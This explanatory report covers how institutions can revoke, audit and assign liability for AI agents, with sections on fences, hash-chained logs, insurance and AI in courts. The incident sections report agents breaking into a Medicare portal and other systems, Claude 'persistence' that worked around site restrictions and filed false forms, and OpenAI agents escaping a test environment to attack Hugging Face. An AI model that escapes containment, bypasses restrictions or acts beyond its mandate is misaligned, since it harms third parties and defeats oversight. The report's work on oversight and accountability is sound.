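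The paper also compares simplified models of ten methods on simulated traffic. When a fifth of the gateways could not receive messages, pushed signals alone never reached them. Checking every request, and refusing it if the check returned an error, blocked a fifth of legitimate use and took 600 messages per gateway. Pushed signals with a second route for missed messages took about eight messages per gateway and let through fewer than one unwanted call per gateway. When half the gateways could not receive messages, this combination exceeded the cost limit the researchers had set beforehand, but having gateways regularly read a shared log of revocations did not.

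Before a council tells an agent's owner that access has been revoked, it should get confirmation from its portal, payment system and document store, and check that nothing from the agent has appeared since the revocation. If any of these systems doesn't reply, the council should tell the owner that it doesn't yet know whether all access has been revoked.

### Queued actions and hired agents

An order can go through even after every service has stopped accepting the agent's token. Suppose the chair seller accepted the order at 2:55 and queued the charge to the owner's card for 6 p.m. The payment program may not check the token again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example in which the controller gets confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the program has exited, but a queued message still causes the unwanted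 action.

The proposed remedy has two steps. First, a central record marks the grant as ended, so nobody can issue new authority under it. Then every service that could carry out an action adds a *fence*, a last-moment check that rejects any action relying on the ended grant, even if the service had already accepted the request. In the paper's tests, a late action went through in both runs that used only cancellation and in the one run that only ended the grant. It was rejected in both runs with a fence. The tests didn't include outside companies' services, and the method depends on those companies agreeing to install fences. When a service can't supply the evidence, the protocol reports the result as indeterminate and never counts a lack of response as success.

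*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running, unseen and unsupervised, after someone terminates the agent that launched them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets out a procedure for withdrawing authority from such agents. When a grant of authority is revoked, the control system invalidates every grant derived from it and alerts the running agents. They stop taking new work, halt or contain whatever is in progress, and report any agents further down the chain that they can't reach. If this takes longer than a declared limit, a person takes over.

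An unreachable agent may never get that alert, so its authority should expire automatically. With a *heartbeat* credential, an agent keeps its authority only while it receives regular renewals, perhaps every ten seconds. If the bakery's agent stopped sending renewals to the drawing agent, the drawing agent would soon lose its authority even if nobody could contact it. But a brief network failure could also interrupt legitimate work.

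The drawing agent may be preparing plans for twenty other cafés, which would suffer if the bakery's owner could shut the agent down completely. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking a single delegation, here the one from the bakery's agent to the drawing agent. Any agent with another valid source of authority would stay active. Zhu and Wang add that shared work may continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another customer's current grant. Otherwise the drawing agent could finish the bakery's job under another café's permission.

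Some actions can't be undone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revoking access can't retrieve information someone has already received. If the agent emailed the owner's insurance certificate to a stranger at 2:50 p.m., she can't get it back by suspending the agent at 3 p.m.

### Sellers who have not heard

Suppose an agent orders £1,900 of chairs at 3:03, after its owner has withdrawn its authority, but the seller doesn't learn of the withdrawal until 3:05. The owner may still have to pay.

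Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal can end an agent's actual authority at any time, effective when the agent has notice. Apparent authority ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission. English law similarly protects outsiders under the *Powers of Attorney Act 1971*. If someone deals with the holder of a revoked power of attorney without knowing of the revocation, the transaction is as valid in that person's favour as if the power still existed. These rules concern human and corporate agents. A court that treated an AI agent as its owner's tool might still hold the owner to an order placed after she withdrew its authority, because the order came from her tool and the seller had no reason to doubt it.

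*AI Agents and the Law* explains that agency law puts this risk on the principal, who is responsible for managing the appearance of authority. A shopkeeper who dismissed a human buyer could phone a few regular suppliers to tell them. An AI agent might have contacted 300 sellers in an afternoon, and the shopkeeper may not know who they are.

Blycha and colleagues propose an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry would link each AI agent to a responsible person or company, and contracts with machine-readable terms would set the agent's authority. Each party would run a program, called a *legal interlock*, that checks an action against those terms before allowing it. Revoking a credential would invalidate every credential derived from it. The revocation would go immediately to the agent's own interlock and on to those of its trading partners, and the registry would record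 it afterwards.

AULA's main legal device is a contract term that treats a revocation sent this way as notice from the moment the registry records it. If the registry recorded it at 3:01, the seller could not claim at 3:03 that it had no notice, and the owner would have a strong argument for not paying. The same contract could divide any losses that arose before the revocation reached the seller. A seller that never received the message could rely on the credential only until it expired, so the owner's exposure would end by then.

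This transfers the risk of delay to the seller, which is fair if the seller can check the registry before accepting a large order. It is much less fair if the registry is down or the message is stuck on a receiving server, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The contract should specify who pays when the system fails. It should also allow emergency stops, because AULA lets the parties agree to notice periods that delay a revocation.

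Contracts bind only the people who sign them. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that legislation would be needed for a registry entry to count as notice to everyone else. They also describe AULA's protections as design claims that still need a formal specification and a threat model. A simulation is under way, but they have not published its results.

### Wrongful suspensions

The owner can end her grant without giving anyone a reason. The software company can stop its program, and the login service can cancel a token, subject to their contracts with her. The council can withdraw only the access it gave, but this may do the most harm, because she has no other council to apply to.

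*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, a changed model or prompt, a leaked credential, unusual patterns of requests and detected prompt injection. Simple facts, such as a changed model version, can trigger a suspension automatically. Unusual requests are much weaker evidence. An agent that sends fifty applications in an hour may be flooding a council, or it may belong to a trade association whose members all waited until the last day to apply.

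A trap designed to catch intruders can also catch a legitimate agent. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) planted a fake access key in a test system, on the usual assumption that no legitimate user would touch it. In one trial, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, chose it instead, and lost its access. The study used small models in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Ghifiardi recommends short, reversible suspensions that affect one agent at a time. Those in the experiments lasted 15 minutes.

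Fifteen minutes can still be too long. Suppose a tenant has until midnight to appeal against an eviction decision, and the tribunal suspends her agent at 11:50 p.m. while she is asleep. If the suspension covered the agent's operator, which had 10,000 customers, and one in 100 of them had a deadline that night, 100 people could lose their chance to file.

A public office could avoid most of this harm by letting a suspended agent deposit documents, which the office would stamp with the time of arrival and leave unprocessed until the applicant confirms them. The office should also contact the applicant directly, since the agent may be faulty. If the office later finds that the suspension was a mistake, it should treat the filing as on time without asking the applicant to prove that the suspension caused the delay. Someone could use deposits to flood the office, so it would need to cap the number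 per applicant.

Appeals should go to someone who can examine the original evidence. This matters when institutions act on one another's decisions, as in a case on the website of HHS, the US health department. A nurse practitioner gave up his California licence following unprofessional conduct, and the state then suspended him indefinitely from its Medicaid programme. Because of that suspension, the federal Medicare programme refused to enrol him and put him on an exclusion list for five years. He appealed, and the judge upheld the refusal because the state had suspended him.

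Public offices may well want to share lists of suspended agents too. If one council suspended the bakery's software company by mistake and fifty others copied the decision, the company might appeal to any of the fifty and learn only that the first council had suspended it. The shared list should give a reason and an expiry date for each suspension, and every council that copied an entry should remove it if the first council reverses its decision.

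### Returning under a new name

A ban on one agent achieves little if its operator can register another within minutes. ERC-8004 is a standard for open registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public databases. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations under the standard by 1 September 2026. Anyone can register an agent cheaply and without permission, so an entry shows only that someone created it. One operator might have thousands of entries.

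An operator can also fake a good reputation for a replacement agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread Sybil-style manipulation of ratings on all three blockchains it examined. On one of them, a single reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. The paper recommends grouping reviewers whose accounts share a funding source and limiting each group's weight. This would make manipulation more expensive, but an operator could still get around the limit by funding its accounts separately.

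Requiring proof that a person is behind an agent would limit the number of new identities more effectively. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) builds on the digital identity that every EU country must offer its residents. In the version that could work with the planned digital wallets, a website receives only confirmation that some person vouches for a visitor, so it can't recognise someone it has banned. In the ideal version, each person would have one pseudonym per website, and a council could refuse a pseudonym without knowing whose it was. The technology for that isn't ready. The pseudonym would also change after a set period, which would presumably end the ban, and a person could rent out their proof to a banned operator. Operators are also often companies, and anyone can form another company.

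Medicare can bar the people behind a business as well as its registration number. *Medicare, Medicaid, and Children's Health Insurance Programs* (Federal Register, 2019) sets out rules for doing this. Until the original bar ends, Medicare may refuse a healthcare provider that it has already barred under a different name, number or business identity. It may also refuse an applicant if it decides that the applicant's links to a sanctioned provider create an undue risk of fraud, waste or abuse.

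A council could likewise ask each operator to name its owners and directors, and check them against those of operators it had barred. It would need to apply the rule about links carefully, because an engineer who left a barred company two years ago may have had nothing to do with its conduct.

Requiring a deposit is another way to discourage repeat offenders, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests that it could help make agents' identities harder to multiply. If an operator earns £5,000 from a batch of false applications and a new registration costs £100, a ban is a minor expense. Losing a £10,000 deposit to the council would outweigh those earnings, but requiring one that large would also exclude the charity with its small benefits agent. The council could instead base the deposit on how many applications an operator wants to send, and require none from an operator that sends only a few.

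## Reconstructing what an agent did and deciding who answers for it

A council can bar an operator or keep its deposit only if it learns that the operator's agent did something wrong. In 2026, several public bodies learned what agents had done on their systems when the companies running the agents admitted it, in two cases nearly twelve weeks later. Each time, one company had built the model, run the agent and set its task, so nobody could dispute whose agent it was. A council would find it harder to establish who was responsible for the bakery's agent.

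### Three cases from 2026

Early on 19 June, an agent running inside OpenAI without the safeguards on the company's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, saying it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

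Part of the delay happened in Australia. OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later told OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, as Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

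If OpenAI's network had signed every request that left it, Services Australia could have checked whose agent was on its portal. OpenAI already had records good enough to reconstruct the breach two months later, but it had no alarm. An alert about the failed attempt at the health institute might have stopped the agent before it turned to Medicare.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police found the tip in the site's records only after that. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them (Fortune's *Anthropic's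 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

A label marking the tip as an automated test would have let the site reject it immediately. The spam filter blocked it anyway, but the filter might also discard a real tip that a witness sent through an agent. Requiring names would be worse, since people have good reasons to report murderers anonymously. The site could instead ask only whether software filled in the form. Anthropic's log could also show that there was no witness behind the tip, which the police could not learn from the form.

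Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published its report on unintended actions, some of them on the websites of federal, state and local agencies. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Most were what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The report doesn't name the agencies, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check that judgement or work out how long each discovery took. But a State Department spokesman confirmed the visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). An article on a small news site, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), dates them to May and August. If so, the first came more than four months before the report.

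If each form had carried an identifier, officials could have found all 20 applications with one search and set them aside together. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Cutting off access probably prevents more harm than an identifier would, but it isn't an option for agents whose job is to use public websites.

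A company can have complete logs and still not know what is in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, it found a set that the first search had missed, including a break-in from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out without finding any further cases as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 working years to do that review. Companies will therefore have to use AI to search these logs, and an institution might reasonably want a different company's model to repeat the search.

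### A duty to report

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created in October 2026, responded to the visa applications by telling AI companies to report and fix rogue behaviour immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They plan a system for laboratories to give the government early warnings. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

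California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. None of the three cases appears to have hurt anyone, so the rule probably would not cover them. A reporting duty would be more useful to public offices if it covered any unauthorised action on their systems, however small the damage, and sent reports to a contact that someone monitors day and night. With such a contact, OpenAI's email would have reached Services Australia's security staff a day and a half sooner.

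Companies will report less if each report becomes evidence against them. To avoid this, American aviation regulators usually waive the penalty when a pilot promptly reports an unintentional violation to a separate safety programme. A public office could likewise waive its fines for operators that report quickly, while still letting injured people claim compensation.

### What to record and who should keep it

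A useful record of an agent's action has at least six parts. For the moment when the bakery's plan reached the portal, they might look like this:

| Part | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The drawing agent, with its software and model versions | Which other plans to recheck |
| Principal | The bakery | Who made the application |
| Grant | A reference to the token: upload a plan, buy a map for up to £40, until Friday at 6 p.m. | Whether the agent stayed within its scope |
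| Action | Uploaded a plan, with a hash of the file | Exactly what it sent |
| Time | Monday, 11:04 p.m., by the council's clock | Whether the grant was still valid |
| Result | Accepted, receipt number 1187 | Whether the action took effect |

The record should include failed attempts, since the first sign of trouble in the Medicare case was a failure. It should also show what the agent was given. If the plan wrongly leaves 2 metres of footway, the owner may have typed the wrong number or the drawing agent may have misread the right one, and which of these happened could decide who pays. The agent's later explanation is weaker evidence than the record, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

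Records of an agent's actions have to outlast the agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets an agent speed up her home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, investigators arrive because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection.

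The operator has the fullest record, but it is also a likely defendant. California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its incidents with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The council can keep its own record of everything that arrives, but it won't know what the owner told her agent. The safest arrangement is for both to keep records and for the operator to give the council a way to detect later changes to the operator's record.

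A *hash chain* does this cheaply. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the entries in the operator's log, and let H be a hash function. The operator calculates a code for each entry:

h₁ = H(r₁)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Each code depends on the entry and on the code before it, so if the operator later edits the second entry, h₂ and every code after it change. Suppose the operator sends the council the latest code every evening, which takes 32 bytes with the common SHA-256 function. If there is a dispute a year later, the council asks for the log, recalculates the chain up to the disputed day and compares the result with the code it stored that evening. A mismatch shows that someone has since altered, inserted or deleted an entry.

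A matching code doesn't show that the log entries were true or complete. The operator could have left the upload out of the log, but then the council would have a receipt number that the log lacks. The operator could also keep two logs and send the council a code from one and the chair seller a code from the other. The council and the seller would notice only if they compared codes for the same evening.

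The council should be able to check the bakery's entries without reading every other customer's. The operator can allow this by arranging the codes in a tree, combining them two at a time until one is left. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the operator shows that entry and about log₂ *n* codes, where *n* is the number of entries, or about 20 codes for a million entries. Public logs of website certificates already work this way.

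### Logs and privacy

A detailed log of the bakery's agent would contain the owner's emails, her insurance certificate and perhaps a remark about her health that she typed while asking about opening hours. If someone used an agent to appeal against a benefits decision, nearly everything in the log might be sensitive. An office that demanded full logs with every application would learn far more about applicants than it does from a paper form. The office should normally get only the six parts in the table, while the operator keeps the rest in case an investigation or court order requires it.

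Europeans can often require a company to delete their personal data, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The operator can avoid this by storing each sensitive item elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain, which can still be verified after the item is deleted. The operator should also add a random number to each item before hashing it, and delete the number with the item. Otherwise someone could guess a short item, hash the guess and compare the result with the hash in the chain.

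Deciding how long to keep the contents is harder. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in until August, so a company that deleted everything after six months might have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked for it. Under English law, an injured pedestrian usually has three years to sue. The council could keep the short record for that long and require the operator to delete private contents sooner unless someone has reported a problem.

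### Who should pay

Suppose a pedestrian trips over one of the bakery's chairs and claims £20,000. The drawing agent had misread a measurement, the bakery's agent submitted the plan without checking it, and the licence took effect by default because no official looked at it in time.

The simplest rule would make the bakery pay. The pedestrian can find it easily, and its owner chose to use an agent for her own benefit. If she is liable for whatever her software does, she has reason to grant it narrow powers and check its work. She also gains nothing by concealing the agent if she would owe the same amount either way.

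But she may not be the person best placed to prevent the accident. Suppose one plan in 200 contains a misread measurement, and one in 50 of those leads to a £20,000 injury. The expected cost is then £2 a plan, so a sensible owner won't measure the pavement again if that takes ten minutes she values at £3. The drawing agent's operator might produce 50,000 such plans a year, with an expected cost of £100,000. It would spend £30,000 on software that caught most of the errors, but only if it had to pay for the injuries.

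The best argument for holding the **operator** liable is that it chooses the tools and instructions, keeps the logs, can stop the agent, and sees enough cases to notice a pattern. But it doesn't control everything that goes wrong. The owner may have supplied a false measurement, or the developer may have changed the model overnight. An operator that had to pay regardless might refuse customers with difficult cases, such as people appealing against an eviction. It might also try to pass the loss back to its customers by contract, as Robinhood does with trading agents, although such a contract wouldn't bind a third party such as the pedestrian. And an owner who runs a free program on her laptop is also the operator, so she would bear the loss under this rule.

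Only the **developer** can retrain a model that keeps misreading plans, and one repair would improve every agent that uses it. Developers are also more likely than small operators to be able to pay. But the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know that someone will use it to measure a pavement in Bradford. If it had to pay for the harm from every such use, it might bar its customers from many harmless ones. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and the original developer may be unable to fix or withdraw the altered copies.

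The EU has moved some way towards this kind of liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a company doesn't produce evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective, so losing the logs is risky. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, so it wouldn't compensate a council for officials' wasted time, and it doesn't apply in England. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent acts outside its mandate.

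Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law does not specify which of them is liable, and a defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

The **council** could also bear part of the loss. It designed the portal, and it let the licence take effect without checking the plan. If it had to pay, it would have a reason to add a warning for narrow pavements or to ask owners to confirm the width. But it would have an even stronger reason to ban agents, since that is the simplest way to avoid paying for their mistakes. Taxpayers would also be paying for an error that a private company made and could have prevented, and English courts are generally reluctant to make a public body pay for failing to stop somebody else's mistake. The case against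 making the institution pay is stronger still where it never admitted the agent, as in Philadelphia. An institution should probably pay only for its own failures, such as accepting an agent's work after revoking the agent's access.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, mainly over events that July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the agents' conduct as the company's own, calling it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". On this view it doesn't matter whether the agents intended anything. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

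California is suing under the law against unfair business practices, claiming that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It is also suing under public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conditions that endanger the community. Public nuisance law fits a continuing danger, such as pollution, better than an attack that has ended. That may be why California stresses what followed, including attacks on other systems and an admission by OpenAI that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

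California wants civil penalties and orders requiring OpenAI to change its conduct. The orders could matter much more than the penalties. The unfair practices law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations. It could be far higher if the court instead counted each customer who saw a misleading statement.

A win for California would strengthen the case for making developers answer for agents they test, but it would settle little about the bakery. OpenAI itself trained these agents and put them in the environment, and no customer chose their tools or wrote their instructions.

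### An AI as a legal person

A court could also treat the agent itself as the defendant. Legal persons need not be human, since companies can be sued, and admiralty courts in many countries allow claims against a ship. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose, for example, would have its own money to lose. The pedestrian could sue that one defendant without working out which company's software had failed. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but the EU has not adopted the idea.

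The main objection to making an agent a legal person is that it could shield the people and companies behind it from liability, as an A-corp that holds only £500 could. A software company would then have less reason to test its agents. The agent would also still need humans to hold its money, receive court papers and decide whether to settle.

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and a Utah law of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. All three laws also rule out personhood for animals and parts of nature. A court in one of these states couldn't order an agent to pay the pedestrian, but the laws don't specify which human or company should pay instead. They might not prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be a human-owned company that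 the AI only manages. Other rules could still obstruct one, such as Delaware's requirement that a corporation's directors be human.

### Who has something to lose

Arbel and colleagues argue that a competent agent, conscious or not, will avoid harmful acts if the penalty would set back its own goals. They are responding to the objection that agents shouldn't be admitted at all because punishment can't deter software, which has no livelihood to lose. Their argument requires the agent to know about the penalty and to have goals that extend beyond the current task. A fine wouldn't deter an agent that stops once it has filed the bakery's form, because the agent has no later goals to set back.

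An institution may not need to deter the agent itself. It can suspend a careless agent whether or not the agent minds, and it can make sure that somebody else has something to lose if the agent misbehaves. A sponsor, such as a trade association that admits its members' agents under its own name, risks losing its own access. Since the sponsor can't read everything a fast agent sends, it would need the right to stop the agent and inspect its logs.

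An operator might buy a bond, in which a financial company, the *surety*, guarantees the operator's obligations to the council up to a fixed sum, such as £100,000. If the operator's agent causes a loss and the operator doesn't pay, the surety pays and then recovers the money from the operator. The operator therefore still has a reason to be careful, and the surety has a reason to refuse operators that it thinks will cause losses or be unable to repay them.

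An insurer normally bears the loss, which helps the pedestrian but weakens the operator's incentive to prevent errors. The insurer can restore some of that incentive by making the operator pay the first part of each claim and by charging more after a bad year. If an operator expects £100,000 of claims and halves its error rate, an insurer that prices the policy accurately could cut the operator's premium by about £50,000. Smaller operators would find it harder to prove that they had improved, because a year with no claims may just be luck.

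Britain already has an insurance rule of this kind for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can limit what it pays an owner who failed to install an essential software update. Under a similar rule for agents, the insurer would pay the victim within months and then argue with the operator and the developer, since it has the lawyers and the right to demand records.

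Insurance works best when accidents are unrelated. Car crashes mostly are, but a faulty update to one popular model could cause thousands of bad applications on the same morning. An insurer that covered many operators would face all their claims at once, so it would probably cap its cover or exclude such events. Some harms might be too large for any insurer or defendant to pay. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Arbel and colleagues cite, proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe, so that developers pay for the risk while they are still able to.

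These arrangements do little about harm that nobody claims for, such as the time Philadelphia's police spent tracing the false tip. An institution could instead set fixed charges as a condition of admission and deduct them from the bond. It might charge £1,000 for each unauthorised action, plus £500 for every day until the operator reports it. A single action reported after 83 days, the length of OpenAI's delay, would cost £42,500. Starting the daily charge on the day of the action gives operators a reason to search their own logs. The charge would have to be much higher when the institution finds the problem first, or an operator that discovered an old incident might keep quiet about it.

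## Hearings and public consultations

A fixed charge can pay for the hours an official spends correcting a bad form, but it does much less to repair a hearing in which a false statement may already have caused somebody to lose a case. People who take part in a hearing also have to do more than people who file a form or pay a fee. When the bakery's agent pays a licence fee, the council only needs the money to arrive. If a neighbour objects to the tables at a committee meeting, councillors may have to hear him before they decide, and they may question him about the noise. A court would also make him swear to tell the truth. When councillors ask how many residents object, they count him once, however many letters he sends.

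An AI agent can write everything a neighbour says at a hearing, but it has no right to a hearing of its own. Institutions are only beginning to work out how to question agents and whether to count them as participants.

### Avatars in court

On 26 March 2025, a New York appeals court played a video from Jerome Dewald, a 74-year-old man representing himself in an employment dispute. The judges realised within seconds that the man on the screen did not exist (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2025). Dewald had permission to show a video but hadn't told the court that an AI-generated avatar would deliver his argument (Robbie, 2025, *US man uses AI-avatar to plead case in court*). One judge told him, "I don't appreciate being misled", and he later apologised (Shein, 2025, *Man Chastised By Angry Judge for Using AI Avatar in Appeals Case*).

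Dewald could probably have avoided most of the trouble by telling the court beforehand that an avatar would speak for him. He was entitled to argue his own case, and a court might well help someone who finds public speaking difficult. But the avatar was a recording that only recited a script, so the judges couldn't interrupt it to test the weak points of the argument, as appeal judges do.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Gabriel Horcasitas's manslaughter conviction but threw out his sentence because of an AI video played at the sentencing. Horcasitas had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident in 2021. In the video, which Pelkey's sister played, an AI likeness of her brother explained at the start that it was made with AI, then forgave his killer in words she had written. The judge praised the video and imposed ten and a half years, although prosecutors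 had asked for nine. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the video presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the court's view that "no disclaimer could cure that error".

The video's effect on the sentence is hard to determine, because it contained a plea for forgiveness but the judge imposed a longer term than the prosecution wanted. The court had no doubt that the video had influenced the sentence, but admitted that the record didn't show precisely how. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that the sister is prepared to read the same words aloud to the same judge at the new hearing, so he will know whose opinion he is hearing.

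An agent could cause the same confusion about someone who is alive. Suppose councillors ask the bakery's agent whether the owner would accept three tables instead of four. The agent can easily produce a plausible answer that she never gave. The council should rely on that answer only if she has authorised the agent to answer on that point or confirms it herself.

### Invented citations

The most common AI problem in courts is a document that cites cases that don't exist. The best-known list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492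 were American (Vaquill, 2026). New entries rose from about three a day to about five. Better searching may explain some of the increase, and the list omits fake citations that nobody noticed.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible. The judges said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but they let the offender's four-year sentence stand.

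Courts mostly punish whoever signed the document. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries. Arizona's Court of Appeals has ruled that filers, including those without lawyers, can be penalized for invented citations even if they did not intend to mislead anyone (Kiowa County Press' *Arizona Court of Appeals*). A federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

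These rules work without identifying an agent, because a judge can penalise the signer whether a chatbot, an agent or a trainee invented the case. They work best on lawyers, who know how to look up a case and could lose their livelihood. But according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), most of the decisions in Charlotin's list involve people representing themselves. Someone fighting an eviction may be unable to pay a fine and may not know how to check a citation. Courts could help by checking citations automatically when a document arrives. Free Law Project, the charity that published Hicks's article, already offers free tools for comparing AI's work with court records. An automatic check would catch invented cases but would be less reliable at catching misdescriptions of real ones.

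### Disclosing AI use

Some judges require filers to disclose that they used AI. Connecticut's state courts instead require lawyers and self-represented people to verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, and threaten penalties that could end a case (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). The federal court for eastern Virginia has said it won't issue AI-specific standing orders, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

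Connecticut's approach seems better for written arguments. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work, so a general disclosure rule would soon put the same sentence on nearly every filing. Judges couldn't use that sentence to identify the filings that contain mistakes, and filers who expected suspicion would have a reason to leave it out. Disclosure is more useful when a court might otherwise mistake software for a person, as in Dewald's case, or when AI has produced the evidence.

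### Unlicensed practice

An AI agent that argued someone else's case would break the rules in most American courts, even if all its citations were real. States generally forbid practising law without a licence, and practising law usually includes advising a particular person about her case as well as speaking for her in court. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI dictate arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. Its chief executive, Joshua Browder, abandoned the plan and said that state bar officials had threatened him with jail.

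England restricts fewer legal tasks. Anyone may give legal advice, but generally only authorised people may conduct litigation for others or speak for them in court. A person without a lawyer can bring a *McKenzie friend*, a lay helper who sits beside her, takes notes and quietly suggests what to say. The helper can't address the judge without permission, and the judge can remove a helper who disrupts the hearing. Acting as a McKenzie friend looks like a sensible first role for an AI agent. The litigant would still speak and answer questions, and the court could require her to name the product and confirm that it keeps her papers confidential.

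Supporters of the licensing rules point out that clients often can't recognise bad legal advice until they have lost, and that a court can discipline a lawyer but not a program. The rules stop companies from openly offering an agent as an advocate, but a tenant can still copy a chatbot's argument into her own filing. She is then the only person checking the argument, though she is probably the least able to. A state could instead license the companies that offer such agents and make them pay for bad advice, so that the tenant would at least have someone to claim against.

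### Proposed Rule 707

US federal judges already screen expert witnesses under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. An expert's opinion must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. A party might avoid this screening by submitting a program's conclusion without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who "pressed the button" but does not know how the system works.

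Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to such evidence. In the committee's latest draft, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The draft's notes suggest that judges ask whether the tests resembled the case, whether anyone independent of the developer evaluated the system, and what records the system keeps. A certificate based on tests on a few hundred straight pavements would therefore do little to support an agent's measurement of a corner site.

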